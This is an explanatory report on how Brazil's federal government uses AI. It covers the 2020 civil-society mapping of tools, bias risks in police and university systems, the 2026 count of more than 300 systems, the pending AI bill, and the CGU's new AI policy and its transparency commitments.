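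An institute like this could help with government AI, depending on what it tests. Britain's, which the government founded in 2023, concentrates on the most advanced models from private developers. A Brazilian institute with the same focus might find that a chatbot gives dangerous advice but never examine the program that refused Ana. To help her, it would need access to the systems that agencies run, including the registers they consult, and permission to publish its findings.

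## What can Brazilians find out about the AI their government uses?

Brazilians can find out that the federal government runs more than 300 AI systems, but the official catalogue is still unfinished. An NGO compiled a detailed public list in 2020, when there were far fewer tools. Since then the government has written new transparency rules, including a policy that the federal comptroller (CGU) adopted for its own AI in December 2026.

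### The 2020 mapping

Transparência Brasil, an organisation that campaigns for open government, set out in 2020 to list the AI tools in use across the federal government. ITS Rio was one of 12 civil society groups that contributed, whose main job was to identify risks. *Governance Recommendations* (Sakai, Galdino and Burg, 2021) describes how the team looked for tools.

According to Mendes (2025), in *Before the AI hype, TB's project was a pioneer in mapping technologies*, the project began when the CGU sent a questionnaire to the 319 federal executive bodies that receive information requests through the government's online system. More than 200 replied, which is a good response, but up to 118 did not and may have had tools they never reported. The team also filed access-to-information requests with seven other institutions, including both houses of Congress and the Supreme Court.

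Finally, the team wrote a program that searched government websites for terms related to AI. They checked 6,195 web addresses by hand and used the results to train a simple statistical model that identifies the words most typical of pages about real AI tools. They published the code so other groups could continue the search. The method can find a tool that an agency forgot to report, but only if someone in government has mentioned it online.

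The team found 44 tools. Of these, 28 made decisions or directly supported an official's decision, and the other 16 helped with internal work. The public interacted directly with only eight, so a citizen would have had little chance of noticing the other 36, including 20 that supported decisions.

It is hard to separate tools that make decisions from tools that only assist. The Supreme Court's Victor links appeals to legal themes the court has already defined. If it assigns an appeal to the wrong theme and no one notices, the appeal could be delayed or handled under the wrong precedent. Sakai and colleagues nonetheless class Victor among the tools that don't influence decisions.

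Their main worry was that tools would learn existing prejudices from their training data. The Federal Police's PalasNET system, for example, used facial recognition and criminal profiling. It had learned from a criminal database that the public knew little about. If that database over-represented black or poor Brazilians, the system could wrongly flag more of them. Another police tool estimated the risk of crime from written text, and might misjudge people who use slang or non-standard Portuguese. Chatbots raised a simpler problem, since people who can't read well or lack a stable internet connection may struggle to get past them.

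The contributors identified these possible harms by reasoning about what might go wrong with each tool, and did not measure how often it did. Some entries are far-fetched, such as the warning that a model for predicting traffic on federal roads might affect free will. The police examples are much more convincing, because a false match can put someone in jail.

Sakai and colleagues made recommendations on four subjects: representative data, human review, data protection, and transparency. Their transparency proposals were the most detailed:

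- agencies should tell anyone who asks which algorithmic systems they use, where and how
- open-source code should come with a description of how the system works and the data used to train it
- if secrecy prevents this, the agency should still disclose the type of algorithm and its input and output variables
- outside experts should audit systems periodically
- agencies should publish an impact assessment before using any system that could affect fundamental rights

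Under the fallback for secret systems, Ana, whose food allowance was refused in the earlier example, would learn that "household wages" was an input but not whose wages were wrong. Impact assessments and outside audits would do more to reveal that the employment register was out of date.

The project also produced a framework for judging government AI. Mendes lists the four kinds of risk it covers: risks from the nature of the tool, discrimination, loss of privacy, and authoritarian abuse of civic space. The framework also rates how transparent the agency has been. In 2021 the federal audit court (TCU) used it as a reference when developing a method for auditing AI. The mapping therefore had some influence inside the state, but this doesn't show that any agency changed or switched off a tool because of it.

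### A dropout score and a student grant

The mapping includes a system called Weka, which the Federal University of Santa Maria used to analyse which students were likely to drop out. Sakai and colleagues feared that the university might deny financial aid to students with high risk scores. Some of those students would then leave for lack of money, which would make the predictions look right. The researchers also warned that counting motherhood or financial hardship as a risk factor would disadvantage women and poor students.

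They did not report that the university had refused anyone aid in this way. The university could just as easily use the scores to offer help to the students who most need it, so the effect on students depends on who receives the scores and what they do with them.

The mapping made public the tool's name, its purpose, the university that ran it and the fact that its variables came from academic databases. The tool's name, Weka, is also the name of a free machine learning toolkit from the University of Waikato in New Zealand. The Brazilian university probably used the toolkit to build its own model, which people can't inspect by reading the toolkit's public code. The account by Sakai and colleagues does not list the variables, give an error rate or explain whether the aid office saw the scores. It describes the situation in 2020, and the university may have changed or dropped the system since.

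If the university refuses a student a grant and she suspects her score was the reason, her best route is probably an ordinary appeal. Brazil's federal administrative procedure law, Law 9.784 of 1999, requires public bodies to give reasons when they deny a right and lets people appeal, usually within ten days. She can also file an access to information request, asking which variables the model uses, how often it is wrong and whether the aid office receives the results. But the university has 20 days to answer, and can take ten more if it gives a reason, so her appeal deadline may pass first. She should appeal straight away and add the answer later.

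The data protection law (LGPD) also lets her check her own records. Its right to a review of "solely" automated decisions is less useful here, because a member of staff would probably have signed the refusal. Sakai and colleagues had the same difficulty throughout the mapping, because it is hard to establish how much the software decided when people and software work together. They asked the data protection agency to read "solely" broadly, since otherwise people might never be able to use the right.

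### More than 300 systems and an unfinished catalogue

On 23 November 2026 the management minister, Esther Dweck, announced that 78 federal bodies were running more than 300 AI systems and that another 600 were in development. The government had counted 182 a year earlier, according to Queiroz (2026), *Governo já opera mais de 300 sistemas de IA*. These figures can't be compared with the 44 tools Transparência Brasil counted in 2020 to calculate a growth rate, because that count included courts and Congress, and many agencies did not respond.

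Institutions outside the minister's 78 bodies also use a lot of AI, so someone looking for a complete picture would have to search well beyond those bodies. Jornal de Brasília's *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos federais e estaduais* (2026) reports a survey by the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) in which 59% of federal and state bodies had adopted AI. An earlier TCU survey found that courts, prosecutors and administrative departments had introduced the most AI.

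Dweck's ministry is developing a Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Catalogue, whose stated purpose is to help agencies share systems with each other. A catalogue for officials could easily cover what they need to reuse a chatbot, such as what it does and how to install it, but leave out what citizens need to know, such as which data it uses about them and how often it gets things wrong.

Dweck admitted that the government has no full catalogue of the data it holds, even after years of work on open data. If an agency doesn't know exactly which registers exist, it will have trouble explaining which one led to a refusal.

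Two services awaiting launch will go beyond answering questions and let citizens change government records through a conversation with AI. Dweck did not name them or explain how the government would log and correct mistakes. The government already runs chatbots on 44 public policies and plans to reach 84 by the end of 2026. The minister said that developers had trained them to work without any errors, but as Queiroz pointed out, she gave no accuracy figures. Nobody should accept that claim without them, and publishing the number of wrong answers in a sample of real conversations would be an easy way to support it.

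### Should the rules come gradually?

The federal executive still has no AI policy that binds every agency. Dweck promised one that would set common guidelines, deal with risks and expand ethical assessments. In the meantime, agencies must follow data protection and information security rules. Some have also written their own rules, and Dweck's ministry adopted an AI policy for itself in April 2026.

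The ministry has a practical argument for moving in steps. When asked at a meeting how the ministry monitored staff who put personal or secret data into AI tools, officials replied that no available tool could track every use. According to minutes on gov.br, the ministry was therefore concentrating on rules, training and clear responsibilities while it gradually improved its controls. More broadly, the TCU (2024) observed in a ruling on AI regulation that early rules could either support or hinder Brazil's national AI strategy. A detailed rule written for the chatbots of 2023, for example, might already suit software that changes official records poorly.

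Critics reply that the systems are already running. Queiroz asked how the government can ensure that hundreds of them meet common standards when it has not finished writing those standards. Guidance and self-assessment forms don't prove that anyone has examined a system or fixed its problems. Dweck did not make clear whether risk assessments would be compulsory, whether they would cover existing systems or what would happen to an agency that ignored the policy. Marina Atoji, Transparência Brasil's programme director, told Mendes that little had changed since 2020 and that citizens still learn little about whether agencies use AI to screen people for public services.

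The critics are right about disclosure. The ministry has already counted more than 300 systems in 78 bodies, so it must have some record of them. It could publish their names, purposes and responsible agencies now and add risk assessments as it completes them. Gradual rules make sense for civil servants' use of chatbots, because it is hard to monitor what every one of them types.

Congress could also impose common duties. The Senate passed the main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Under the bill, the obligations for a system depend on the risk it poses to people and their fundamental rights, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. A Chamber committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). The bill was still pending in May 2026. It was expected to return to the Chamber's agenda with the government's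 companion bill on AI supervision, according to an opinion article published that month in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026).

The Senate's text classifies software that assesses eligibility for essential public services as high-risk. People affected by high-risk systems would gain the right to receive an explanation, contest the decision and have a human review it. The original 2023 bill went further, requiring public bodies to consult the public before using a high-risk system, record who used it and for what purpose, and publish their preliminary assessments. The Senate rewrote the bill before passing it, and the Chamber can change it again.

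These rights would help the student in Santa Maria more than the LGPD does, if the dropout model affected her grant. They might not help Ana, because the Senate's definition of AI covers systems that infer from data how to produce a result, and the simple program that refused her arguably doesn't do that.

### The CGU's audit and its own rules

The CGU criticised the government's AI rules the day after Dweck's speech. *CGU cobra regras obrigatórias e transparência para uso de inteligência artificial* (Nogueira, 2026) reports that its auditors found the rules weak and fragmented across public bodies, and called for mandatory rules and more transparency. The Digital Government Secretariat, part of Dweck's ministry, answered that it was already preparing a unified policy. The criticism fits the government's own figures, which show that only 44 bodies had AI guidelines in 2025. Weak rules make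 it less likely that anyone will find out if a system treats people badly, though they don't prove that any particular system does.

The CGU then issued a policy on its own use of AI, dated 2 December 2026. The policy has 32 articles and gives existing systems and those in development 180 days to comply, until about the start of June 2027. It applies only to the CGU, so it creates no duties for an agency that hands out benefits.

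The rules on human responsibility are fairly strong. Queiroz (2026), in *CGU institui política de IA e preserva propriedade das soluções tecnológicas*, reports that staff must review what AI produces, with more scrutiny where the risks are greater. Officials remain personally responsible for their decisions and must give their own reasons. An investigator therefore can't justify a penalty against a company by citing an AI-generated score, although a busy official could still copy the software's reasoning into the file.

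The transparency rules have more exceptions. The CGU must tell users when a system uses AI, but only "whenever possible" and where this suits the context. It must explain algorithms in proportion to their risk, subject to limits for personal data, security, legal secrecy and the CGU's sensitive activities. It must also keep track of the data behind its systems, again whenever possible. Some secrecy is reasonable for a body that investigates fraud, but the most sensitive systems are often the riskiest, so the limits may apply most to the systems that the policy requires the CGU to explain in the most detail.

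The policy also makes the CGU the owner of systems developed for it, unless a contract states otherwise. This could help transparency, because the CGU would find it harder to refuse an information request by citing a supplier's trade secrets. The supplier of an underlying commercial model would keep its rights in that model.

### Applying the IRM's questions to one promise

The questions that the OGP's Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) asks about openness commitments are well suited to the promise to tell users about AI. The ratings below are inferred from the IRM's criteria and are not Steibel's.

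**Is it specific?** The promise is only slightly specific. It names an action and a deadline, but the CGU decides when a notice is possible and suits the context. The policy doesn't set a number of systems or standard wording. Steibel rated the old open data commitment as medium because it named two pilot projects, so a low rating seems fair here.

It is relevant to the public because it gives people access to information, but it doesn't let them take part in decisions or make the CGU answer for its mistakes. Because it protects "users", it could also leave out the people with most at stake. For example, a civil servant under investigation doesn't use the program that flagged her, so the CGU might never have to tell her about it.

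The duty to give notice has only minor potential to change practice, because people learn from a notice only that a system exists. If the duty covered every agency that decides on benefits, the impact could be moderate, since people would at least know to ask about the software.

The public can only partly check whether CGU systems carry a notice. In June 2026 the CGU launched Informa.BR, an AI tool that finds public information and lets people follow their access requests (*CGU lança Informa.BR com IA para acesso a dados públicos*, Jornal de Brasília, 2026). After the deadline, anyone can open it and look for a notice, much as Steibel once searched a government portal for guidance that officials said was there. Outsiders can't do this for internal systems without a list of them. There is also no published count of CGU systems that carry a notice today, so a researcher couldn't measure improvement.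 The TCU made a similar criticism of the national AI strategy, which had no baseline, indicators or targets.

The CGU could easily write a better promise. For example, it could promise that by June 2027 it will publish a list of all its AI systems, with the purpose, data sources and latest error rate of each, and put a notice on every system the public uses. It could also promise to give the legal reason for any detail it has to withhold. This would probably earn a high rating for specificity, and a journalist could check most of it in an afternoon.

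Outsiders have reason to want promises they can check without relying on the CGU. Six of its directors resigned in November 2026 to protest the withholding of federal audits and changes to the government's transparency rules, according to *Diretores da CGU renunciam em protesto contra represamento de auditorias* (Ramalho, 2026). The CGU released its critical audit of AI that same week, but if it can delay other audits, the public can't count on seeing the next AI audit in time.
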